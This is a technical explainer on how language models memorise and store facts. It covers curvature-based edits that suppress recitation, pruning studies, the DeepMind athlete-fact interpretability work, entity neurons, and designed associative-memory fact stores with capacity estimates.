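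This is the clearest separation of memory from skill in the experiments. But the wrong labels, like the wrong sums in that model, are exceptions to a rule, so the result may not apply to ordinary facts.

### Memorised or just rarely used?

Arithmetic is the hardest case for a simple division between facts and skills. It follows a rule, but the curvature edit damages it even more than it damages closed-book recall. It remains unclear whether the edit erased memorised sums or disrupted a calculation.

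The research on arithmetic is compatible with either explanation. If a model relies on narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, few passages will use each one, so its average curvature will be low. A general addition rule could also have low curvature if few passages contain sums. An addition rule and the name of a chief executive will have similar curvature if ordinary text requires them equally rarely.

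The dividing line may therefore be better described as one between narrowly used and widely used weights. This fits both the split between rare and common facts and the loss of arithmetic. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, similarly describes the flat directions as holding memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns". Estimating curvature from text full of arithmetic would test this directly. If the pieces needed for sums then moved to the top of the ranking, their low position in the original experiment would reflect how rarely the sample used them.

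Information about curvature may not be needed to suppress recitation. On OLMo-2 7B, SVD worked about as well as the curvature edit without using any. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's strongest pieces may align with the most common patterns in its input, but they didn't test this. The curvature edit did better in the vision model and in a smaller version of OLMo-2, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD. Merullo and colleagues report the 7B model's task scores only for the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet, so it is unclear whether SVD also spares logic and damages arithmetic.

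The choice of layers matters too. Ranking the pieces needs no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used such examples to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove. They tried early, middle and late layers, alone and in groups of up to three. The results show that the method works in some layers, but not that flat directions hold memorised text throughout the model. Goodfire concedes that the method can be heavy-handed, and hopes to choose the settings without memorised examples in future.

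There may not be a single best place to edit. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four small language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They replaced layers with ones that hadn't learned the wrong labels. For most combinations of model and task, replacing one layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In two tasks they examined closely, they had to replace 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to undo it completely. Later layers mattered more on tasks where the model did better on new examples. If memorised text is similarly spread out, the best layers for suppressing one kind of text may be wrong for another.

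### Tests with exact curvature

K-FAC's approximation could have created some of the separation between memorised and ordinary text. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* by calculating each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, in models small enough to allow it.

They first trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels, and it memorised all the noise images. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier's accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but it recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored more directions, so they could not separate the two there.

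They then trained a classifier on photographs, 10% of which were mislabelled. Near the end of the network, the separation was clear when they measured curvature using only correctly labelled photographs, and weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. When they edited all the layers together, the separation appeared only if they left out the mislabelled photographs. This could limit the method's use in language models, because a developer may not know which passages to leave out.

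Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature in each direction. As expected from the averaging argument, ordinary photographs contributed most in the sharpest directions and noise images contributed most in the flattest. But mislabelled photographs contributed the same proportion from the sharpest directions to the flattest. The simple idea that each memory has its own flat direction therefore fits the memorised noise better than the memorised labels.

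The third experiment is closer to the question of facts and skills. A small transformer was given input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. It first learned to work out new rules from the pairs, then lost much of this skill as it memorised the rules used in training. Removing the flat directions from the MLP in its second block made it worse on memorised rules but better on new ones, recovering about half of the lost performance. The memorised rules had therefore partly hidden a skill that was still in the weights. Removing flat directions from the attention layer in the same block only made performance worse.

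A simple mathematical model shows why this kind of edit might help, and how it could also remove something useful. Each training example has $r$ informative numbers, which predict its label, and a *barcode* of $d$ random numbers, which don't. Some of the labels are wrong. With a limited number of examples $n$, a linear model will use the barcodes to fit the wrong labels. Deleting its barcode weights after training reduces its expected squared error on new examples by

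$$\sigma^2\, \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 10 informative numbers and 100 barcode numbers, the reduction is 0.11$\sigma^2$ for 1,000 examples and 0.53$\sigma^2$ for 300.

This formula assumes that the researcher knows which numbers belong to the barcode. In a trained network, the researcher has to guess from the curvature and can mistake a weak but informative feature for part of the barcode. In the case with 1,000 examples, this happens when the feature's variance is below about 1.32, compared with 1 for each barcode number. Removing the flattest directions then removes useful information along with the memories. If few labels are wrong, keeping every direction gives the best predictions. Arithmetic in OLMo-2 could be a weak feature of this kind, but Bernstein and colleagues didn't test language models of that size and warn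 that the pattern may change in larger models.

### Writing new facts into flat directions

If changing weights in flat directions affects few inputs, those directions should be a good place to add facts. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *CrispEdit*. They used K-FAC to measure curvature on Wikipedia text, then trained the model on 3,000 new answers to factual questions. At each training step, they removed the part of the weight change that pointed in the sharpest directions.

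The edited model gave the new answer to 80.5% of the questions when they appeared in a question-and-answer format. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69.5%. Ordinary training on the same answers reduced the GSM8K score to 50.0%, so restricting the changes to flat directions protected the model's mathematical ability.

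This result does not necessarily conflict with the sheep problem, where mathematics suffered because the model had lost its flat directions. Merullo and colleagues deleted what was already in those directions, while Ikram and colleagues made smaller changes in a space with a huge number of directions. The two groups also used different models and edited different matrices. A school mathematics problem requires reading and reasoning as well as calculation, so it can depend on both sharp and flat directions.

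Their tests don't show whether the new facts displaced old ones. The flat directions seem to hold rare facts, such as the names of chief executives, so general tests of knowledge and mathematics might not detect the loss of a few.

### What pruning had already suggested

Before the curvature edit, researchers had seen models lose abilities in a similar order when compressed. *Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models with up to 33 billion weights and tested how well the models recalled facts and used information in the prompt.

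They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
| Questions where the prompt contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning to classify points from examples in the prompt | 60% |

The model can't correctly answer the questions with contradictory information from memory. Its accuracy on them held up under the heaviest pruning, so its advantage on open-book questions didn't come only from having two sources for the same answer.

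The main pruning method, SparseGPT, removes weights while keeping each layer's output as close to unchanged as possible on a small sample of text. Like the curvature edit, it tends to protect what the model uses most on ordinary text. Jin and colleagues mention two other studies from the same year that also found pruning especially harmful to tasks requiring knowledge.

More recent work suggests that recitation also depends on parts of the model that the curvature edit does not change. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that mattered little for ordinary language tasks from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models. This reduced how many passages the models could recite while preserving most of their ability to predict text. In one comparison, GPT-2-XL recited 473 passages after this targeted pruning and 330 after random pruning, but random pruning severely damaged its language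 ability. A model that can barely write will also recite less, so a drop in recitation is weak evidence that memorized text was selectively removed unless the model's other abilities are also tested.

Pruning is weaker evidence for the directions claim than the curvature edit. Jin and colleagues also found that facts were lost before skills when they compared large models with smaller ones that had never been pruned. The smaller models had no fact-storing weights removed, so their poorer recall must have another cause. The simplest explanation is limited capacity, since Varma and colleagues found that memorising takes more resources with each added fact. A model with fewer weights would then lose facts before skills even if both used the same directions.

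## Why might a large set of random facts have no readable internal explanation?

Removing flat directions can make a model forget a chief executive's name without showing how the weights stored it. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain neuron by neuron how a model stores facts in *Fact Finding*, the December 2023 series of posts about which sports athletes play. They largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, and argued that such an explanation may not exist.

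### Narrowing the lookup to five layers

The team gave Pythia 2.8B the sentence "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They repeated this with 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. To exclude most lucky guesses, they used only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

They chose this task because the separate parts of a name reveal little about the answer. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can recall "basketball". The Google DeepMind team then simplified the model in stages, counting its layers from 0:

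1. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. They replaced everything from that layer onwards with a fixed linear readout built from the head's weights and the output table. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.
2. They applied the readout to earlier layers and found that it already gave the right sport for about 90% of athletes after layer 6.
3. They removed the text before the name, which made little difference, and the attention heads from layer 2 onwards. With both changes, accuracy after layer 6 was 85%.
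4. For names with two tokens, they replaced layers 0 and 1 with a simple sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name.

The remaining five MLP layers (2 to 6), with about 50,000 neurons, identified the right sport for 86% of the athletes with two-token names.

The team call the output of these layers a *multi-token embedding*. A model's input table has a vector for "Michael" and another for "Jordan", but none for Michael Jordan the basketball player. The early layers build one that has directions for his sport and other attributes. This matches the first step in the account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues. The remaining question was how the five layers turn a sum of two name vectors into a sport.

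### Two hypotheses about the five layers

A linear readout of the summed names couldn't reliably separate real basketball players from invented people. It would give Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan the same combined score for basketball as two invented people, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real players scored above the threshold for basketball, at least one of the invented people would too.

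A neuron can avoid this by computing a logical AND:

$$\text{ReLU}(M + J - 1),$$

where $M$ is 1 if the first name is Michael, $J$ is 1 if the last name is Jordan, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

The simplest hypothesis that the Google DeepMind team tested was *single-step detokenisation*, in which many neurons independently perform such ANDs directly on the name's tokens, and each outputs every fact the model has stored about the athlete. The five layers would then work in parallel. But performance dropped significantly when the team cut the links between pairs of layers, especially the links from layer 2.

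The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his draft year and his role in *Space Jam*. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, his draft year (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

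A third test measured how far each neuron's activity departed from simple addition:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither}),$$

where $E$ is the neuron's average activity on names of each kind. A neuron that only adds the two names scores 0, and a perfect AND scores 1. Among neurons that fed the head in layer 16, the neuron's own nonlinear function typically accounted for only about 23% of this excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have begun combining the names. The team made many subjective choices in this experiment and warn against relying on it too heavily, but the cut links also point to intermediate steps.

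Their second hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, included such steps. In computing, a hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The first few layers might scramble the names so that the vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith are no more alike than those for any other two people. Later layers could then match each scrambled vector to a sport without confusing people who share part of a name.

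| If the early layers only scramble names | What the team found |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier should do no better than chance until the lookup begins | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5 |
| Known and unknown names should produce outputs of similar size | Known names produced larger outputs |
| The outputs should lose the additive structure of the names | Most layers' outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing it |

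The first two results rule out the strict version. The third is compatible with a weaker version, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also start to recall the sport.

The weaker version was very hard to test. A neuron in layer 5, for example, responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with an average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. To find out whether the neuron was looking up the sport or amplifying an earlier answer, the team removed everything in each athlete's vector that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still scored 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The team first took this as a sign of lookup, then realised that noise in the vectors could have let a shared "baseball" signal survive the removal.

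### The argument that only a lookup table remains

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team considered whether the task itself might explain their failure. They distinguish a *microfeature*, a property of one example or a few closely related ones, from a *macrofeature*, which many examples share and which could support a general rule. Being Michael Jordan is a microfeature, while having the first name George is a macrofeature. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

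1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to predict the answer. If one did, seen examples would help with new ones, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation.
2. A circuit explanation divides a computation into simple steps, with intermediate results that a person can interpret in terms relevant to the task.
3. The intermediate results of a pure lookup can therefore only be irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary combinations of microfeatures.
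4. Irrelevant macrofeatures don't determine the answer, and an arbitrary combination of microfeatures has no meaning beyond the list of examples in it.
5. The only explanation left is the full list of inputs and outputs, which is the lookup table itself.

The first premise needs the words "before the lookup" because "plays basketball" is also a macrofeature, but the network represents it only after the lookup. Pythia's five layers also pass along the information that an athlete's first name is George. A researcher can read the first name there, but it doesn't explain how the model gets to "baseball".

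To illustrate the fourth premise, the team describe a hypothetical neuron that computes

$$3 \times \text{is\_LeBron\_James} + 1 \times \text{is\_Aaron\_Judge} + \dots$$

This formula is exact, but James plays basketball and Judge plays baseball, so the neuron doesn't stand for a sport. Several such neurons can still give the right answers together. In this invented example, a positive number favours basketball and a negative one favours baseball:

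| | LeBron James | Aaron Judge | Tim Duncan | George Brett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | −2 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | **2** | **−2** | **2** | **−2** |

Every neuron favours the wrong sport for at least one athlete, but all four totals are right. Training selects only for numbers that add up correctly, so the numbers in any single row need not mean anything.

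A researcher could write a list like this for any network with a finite set of inputs, including one that has learned a skill. But a skill may allow a better description. If a neuron in an image classifier is active on every picture with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a vertical edge on the left" can replace the list. The argument is that there is no such replacement for pure memorisation.

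### Random tables in small networks

Athletes' names are not perfectly random, so the team also trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. They found these networks no easier to interpret and left the experiments out of the fourth post because the results were all negative. Without the details, readers can't judge how thorough the search was.

Adam Newgas, an independent researcher, described a similar experiment in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025). A network with one hidden layer received two inputs, standing for an entity and a question, and had to reproduce a random table of zeros and ones. Newgas shows how two neurons could store a small table by hand, with one row per entity and one column per question:

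$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron is active for entities 1 and 3 on questions 1 and 3. It groups these entities only because their answers happen to match on those questions, so the grouping would no longer work if one of the answers changed.

The trained networks were messier, spreading the table across all their neurons, using fractional values and subtracting some contributions from others. Newgas couldn't fully explain how they fitted so much into so few weights. In *My failed AI safety research projects Q1 Q2 2025*, Newgas concludes that the circuits depend on coincidences in the random facts. Statistics might describe these coincidences, but the coincidences have no further meaning to interpret.

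### How short can the explanation be?

Random facts also set a minimum length for any complete explanation. If each of 1,500 athletes is equally likely to play any of three sports, there are $3^{1500}$ possible tables. Identifying the right one takes

$$\log_2 3^{1500} = 1500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2377 \text{ bits}$$

on average, whatever the encoding. A few tables have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but there aren't enough short descriptions for the rest. Fewer than one table in 500 could save even ten bits.

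The answers to all 12,769 addition problems modulo 113 would take about 87,000 bits to record if they were random. Because they follow a rule, a one-line formula can produce them all.

The calculation rules out a short explanation of random facts, but a long one could still be readable. For example, anyone could read a printed list of 1,500 athletes and their sports. The calculation also doesn't mean that Pythia has to store these facts compactly. Its five layers have roughly 256 million weights, far more than 2,377 bits require, although the same layers also have to store everything else they contribute to the model.

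A readable layout might have one neuron for each athlete, which the Google DeepMind team considered possible but highly inefficient. In Pythia, each neuron has 2,560 input weights and as many output weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, one neuron's weights could hold about 10,000 bits, while an athlete's sport needs only 1.6. The neuron could also supply other facts about the same person, but that probably wouldn't reduce the waste enough to justify a neuron for every minor athlete.

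### Weak points in the argument

The first premise is secure because pure memorisation, by definition, has no useful macrofeatures. It is less clear whether real facts are pure memorisation. The cultural origin of a name might hint at a sport, and facts about the same person often go together. A model that stores that someone plays for the Chicago Bulls can infer both basketball and the NBA, which makes "plays for the Bulls" a meaningful intermediate step. The researchers accept that such rules of thumb can be readable, and they apply their argument only to what the rules leave unexplained. They believe that this is most of the athlete task because the model is far more accurate than it could be by guessing from names.

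A more serious problem is that the five layers might have been unreadable for reasons unrelated to facts. In January 2024, an update in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, described a failure to understand small networks that classify handwritten digits. Adding a single hidden layer made the networks inscrutable, even though digits have plenty of macrofeatures, such as loops and straight strokes, and the networks can classify digits they haven't seen. The five layers in Pythia may therefore have been hard to read partly because researchers lack good tools for MLP layers.

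Another toy model, however, suggests that having a rule does help make a circuit readable. Spreading a computation over many neurons makes it harder to read, but not necessarily unreadable. In *Compressed Computation* (2025) and *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. Every neuron contributed to every output, so the circuit was as spread out as the one for random facts, but Newgas could sketch how it worked.

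The fourth premise also treats a combination of microfeatures as meaningless. That is fair for the neuron that mixes James and Judge, but a neuron for James alone would be easy to understand. The argument shows that a network has no general pattern to use as an intermediate step, but it doesn't rule out that the network first identifies the person and then retrieves the facts.

### Neurons for individual people and places

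Some models seem to do this for well-known entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for *entity cells*, neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

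The researchers tested whether the neurons mattered by multiplying the neurons' activity by negative numbers. Multiplying the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 cut the model's recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

They then replaced the name in each question with "X", gave "X" the average vector for an entity, and activated the neuron for the missing person or place. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included. A correct answer was among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated the neuron for a different entity. The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in other languages.

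These results have several limits:

- Multiplying a neuron's activity by −3 does more than switch it off. The neuron then adds the opposite of its usual vector, which could disrupt recall even if the model has other ways to identify Obama.
- Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each activated neuron from a range that went up to 200 times the usual difference from the average. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better.
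- The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tested.
- Some neurons cover more than one entity. Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid.

A model may also have too few neurons to give each entity its own. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, so if the model knows more entities than that, some can't have their own neuron in those layers. Obscure people, who make up most of a large store of facts, may be among them.

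Entity cells weaken the claim that a fact lookup has no readable intermediate steps. "This is Barack Obama" is a readable step, and a model can apparently represent it with a single neuron. But it is still a microfeature, and knowing what the neuron represents doesn't reveal whom Obama married. Yona and colleagues think these neurons give access to facts that other circuits store in a distributed way. For famous entities, researchers may therefore be able to identify which entity the model is looking up, but they still have no rule that predicts the facts stored about it.

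Readable associations might exist even without dedicated neurons. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that a weight matrix can connect a "Michael Jordan" direction to a "basketball" direction when both are spread over many neurons. Beckmann proposes looking for such connections by dividing the largest weight leading to an output feature by the sum of all its incoming weights, ignoring signs. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9, which suggests recall from one input. Ten equal weights give 0.1, which suggests a combination of many inputs.

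Beckmann hasn't tested this on a trained model, and the argument applies most directly to a single matrix. An MLP layer has two matrices, with each neuron's nonlinear function in between. If "Michael Jordan" is spread over thousands of neurons, a researcher may have to account for all of them to explain how the layer produces "basketball".

### Reading what the layers produce

The early layers' output may be readable even if their computation is not. A linear readout could recover an athlete's sport from the multi-token embedding, so the Google DeepMind team recommend studying the vectors that the early layers produce without trying to explain how those layers compute them. Researchers already treat the input embedding table this way, since no one expects to find an algorithm behind each token's vector.

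*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) later found other readable signals in Gemma 2 models. Some directions respond almost exclusively to entities the model knows, and others to entities it doesn't. The clearest were in the middle layers and worked across different types of entity. These directions are macrofeatures, but they indicate only whether the model recognises a name, not which facts go with it.

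In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with more interpretable components trained to imitate them. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they could trace features for particular tokens to features for more abstract concepts, including basketball. This gives a readable account of what the layers contribute but doesn't show how the original neurons compute it.

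A model may also store random facts separately from the procedure that uses them. In the small models in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), each subject's vector held that subject's attributes, and the MLP selected the one needed to answer the question. When the researchers wrote new random facts into the vectors without changing the MLP, it still selected the right attribute with substantial accuracy. The selection procedure was therefore general and readable, even though the facts were arbitrary.

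The team acknowledge that if researchers treat the lookup as a black box, it may be hard to check that they have found every fact the layers add. This is a problem for anyone who wants to delete information.

Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, largely agreed with the team's conclusion in a reply to the posts. He pointed to canary strings, random sequences that people add to a dataset so they can later detect whether a model was trained on it. Models can often reproduce these strings, which have no macrofeatures. Chan thought better tools would probably find a feature for a famous name like Michael Jordan, as the entity cells now suggest, but he doubted they would help with canary strings. He hoped that no important reasoning depends mainly on unreadable memorisation, so that researchers could understand the circuits that use facts without understanding how the model stores them.

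Nanda later called the project's results fairly negative, though he still considered the analysis of the wider recall circuit good. He recommended other approaches, including the kind of replacement components used in *Circuit Tracing*. By a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he no longer expected interpretability research to reverse-engineer models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move towards methods they can test on practical safety problems. That change concerns much more than factual recall, so it adds little evidence that facts in particular are unreadable.

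## Can a store of random facts be designed and understood as a whole?

The argument that pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps applies to networks that researchers analyse after training. Researchers can also understand a fact store by building one. If they set the weights by a known rule, they can explain why the store gives the right answers, how many facts it can hold and how it fails when it is too full, even if no neuron is meaningful on its own.

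### Storing facts in one matrix

The simplest recipe is a *linear associative memory*, which uses a single weight matrix. Each subject $x$ has a key vector $e_x$, and its answer $f(x)$ has an answer vector $u_{f(x)}$. To store $N$ facts, multiply each answer vector by its key and add up the results:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top.$$

To look up a subject $q$, multiply $W$ by $e_q$ and compare the result with every answer vector. The score for answer $y$ is

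$$u_y^\top W e_q = \sum_x (u_y \cdot u_{f(x)})(e_x \cdot e_q).$$

Suppose every vector has length 1. For the right answer, the term with $x = q$ equals 1 × 1, and the other terms are interference from other facts. The dot product of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so each interfering term, a product of two such dot products, is about $1/d$. These terms are negative as often as positive, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt N/d$ in size.

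With $d = 100$, the matrix has 10,000 weights:

| Facts stored | Contribution of the right fact | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 |

To recall a fact correctly, the matrix has to give the right answer a higher score than every wrong one. With noise of 0.3, the highest of 1,000 wrong scores is usually more than three times the typical noise, or about 1, so the matrix gets many of its 1,000 facts wrong. With 100 facts, the highest wrong score stays well below 1. Because the highest of $N$ random scores rises slowly as $N$ grows, the matrix needs roughly $N \log N$ weights, rather than $N$, to store $N$ facts.

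Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that this recipe almost always works once $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$. They assumed random vectors, a different answer for each subject, and a lookup that only has to rank the right answer first. When they trained such matrices, the number of weights needed for 99% accuracy grew in proportion to $N \log N$.

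If the keys were exactly perpendicular, they would not interfere, but only $d$ of them would fit. Superposition makes the store efficient because slight overlaps between keys raise the limit from about $d$ facts to about $d^2$.

The assumption about shared answers excludes cases such as athletes' sports. If 1,500 athletes are split equally among three sports, "basketball" appears in 500 terms. In each of those terms, the first dot product is 1 instead of about 0.1, so the noise in the score for "basketball" rises to about $\sqrt{500}/\sqrt{100} = 2.2$. In the worst case, the matrix can hold only about $d$ facts.

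### Spreading every fact over every neuron

Nichani and colleagues extended the recipe to an MLP. Each neuron gets random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are a sum of all the answer vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on how well the neuron's incoming weights match that subject's key. With enough neurons, the layer's output is approximately

$$\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,(e_x \cdot e_q)^k.$$

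Raising each match score to the power $k$ suppresses interference. If $k = 3$, a perfect match of 1 stays at 1, while an accidental match of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store $md$ facts, up to logarithmic factors.

A researcher who inspected one of these neurons would find a random direction and a blend of all $N$ answers, but a single line describes what the whole layer does.

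A store can also have readable neurons, but this can take many neurons. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) use perpendicular vectors and give each pair of a subject and a possible answer its own three neurons. One of the three responds to the subject and the relation and outputs the answer. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, this design needs 3 million neurons.

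Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP. In their experiments, networks with fewer MLP weights still recalled nearly every fact if they had more attention weights. This is a reason to expect different families of language models to store facts in different components, as studies of GPT-type and Qwen-type models suggest.

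### How many bits fit in a weight?

Allen-Zhu and Li got their estimate of 2 bits per weight by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 300 possible universities, 263 employers and so on, one person's details come to about 48 bits, not counting the name. They used 50 sentence templates for each attribute to vary the wording.

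After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, or the facts about one person for every 24 weights. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures.

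In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random token sequences, which have no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation by how much a model helps compress its training data. For example, recording one of 1,024 equally likely tokens takes 10 bits. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it takes only 1 bit, so the model has stored 9 bits about it. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average memorised per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

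The figure from the biographies measures fact recall. The model has to connect a person with an attribute across many wordings, and also has to learn the language around it. The figure from the random sequences measures something closer to verbatim memorisation, where only the exact order of tokens matters.

Neither number holds for every language model. The 2026 paper *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* repeated the random-data measurement on its own family of small transformers and reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight, depending on how the line is fitted. Irrelevant text in the training data also lowers capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting a special marker in front of the biographies reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

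*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they store, using a working range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The same facts could imply twice as many weights at 2 bits as at 4.

### Computing an MLP from a list of facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give a recipe that comes closer to the efficiency of trained networks. They calculate the weights directly from the facts, without gradual training. Their neurons are *gated*, as in many recent models: each one multiplies two readings of its input, and one of these, the gate, passes through a nonlinear function first. The recipe has three steps:

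1. Give each answer a short code. For each answer, find the output vector that best separates it from all the others, then use a random matrix to compress that vector from $d$ numbers to $m$. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, implies that $m$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, provided the answer vectors aren't too tightly packed.
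2. Map each subject to its answer's code, one number at a time. Choose the gates at random. The output then depends linearly on the remaining weights, so each fact gives one linear equation. For almost any set of keys, the equations have an exact solution if there are at least as many of these weights as facts.
3. Expand the code back to $d$ numbers with the same random matrix. The output now matches the right answer's vector better than any other.

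For example, suppose there are 1,000 facts, the vectors have 100 dimensions, and each code has 30 numbers. Producing one number of the code for every fact means solving 1,000 equations, one per fact. Ten neurons have enough adjustable weights to do this (10 × 100 = 1,000), so the whole code needs 30 × 10 = 300 neurons. Producing all 100 output numbers exactly, without a code, would take 100 × 10 = 1,000 neurons.

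A special case illustrates step 2. Suppose the key for a name has +1 in the slot for the first name and −1 in the slot for the last name, and each neuron's gate opens only when the number in its own slot is positive. For Michael Jordan, only the "Michael" neuron opens. Its other weights form a row with one entry per last name, and the −1 selects the "Jordan" entry and reverses its sign. The weight matrix is therefore a table with first names as rows and last names as columns. With ordinary keys and random gates, each weight depends on the whole list of facts and the table is no longer visible, but the method of calculation is the same.

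When the answer vectors are well spread out, the number of weights in the constructed MLPs grows as $F \log F$ for $F$ facts. This is the slowest growth possible if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because choosing among $F$ answers takes $\log_2 F$ bits per fact. The constructed MLPs still needed about 20 times as many weights as trained ones.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, narrowed this gap to between 6 and 10 times with a different recipe. ("Hebbian" refers to storing facts by adding up products of keys and answers, as in the matrix above.) For the simplest version, with random keys and answers, they prove that the right answer leads every other by at least

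$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is the noise formula for the single matrix again, with $md$ in place of $d^2$ and a logarithm to cover the worst case. The same explanation therefore covers both stores.

### Swapping one set of facts for another

An MLP that answers correctly when given an exact key may fail inside a transformer, because attention mixes the key with information from other tokens. The right answer must then score far enough above the others that this interference doesn't change the result. Dugan and colleagues found that adjusting the answer vectors to fit more facts into an MLP made those facts harder for the transformer to retrieve. They also had to change the transformer itself, for instance by removing the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP.

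They then tested whether the facts could be replaced all at once. A one-layer transformer learned to write sentences about books and their authors while relying on a fixed MLP for the facts. After they swapped in an MLP holding different facts, the transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time without further training, and its loss on other words rose by less than about 3%.

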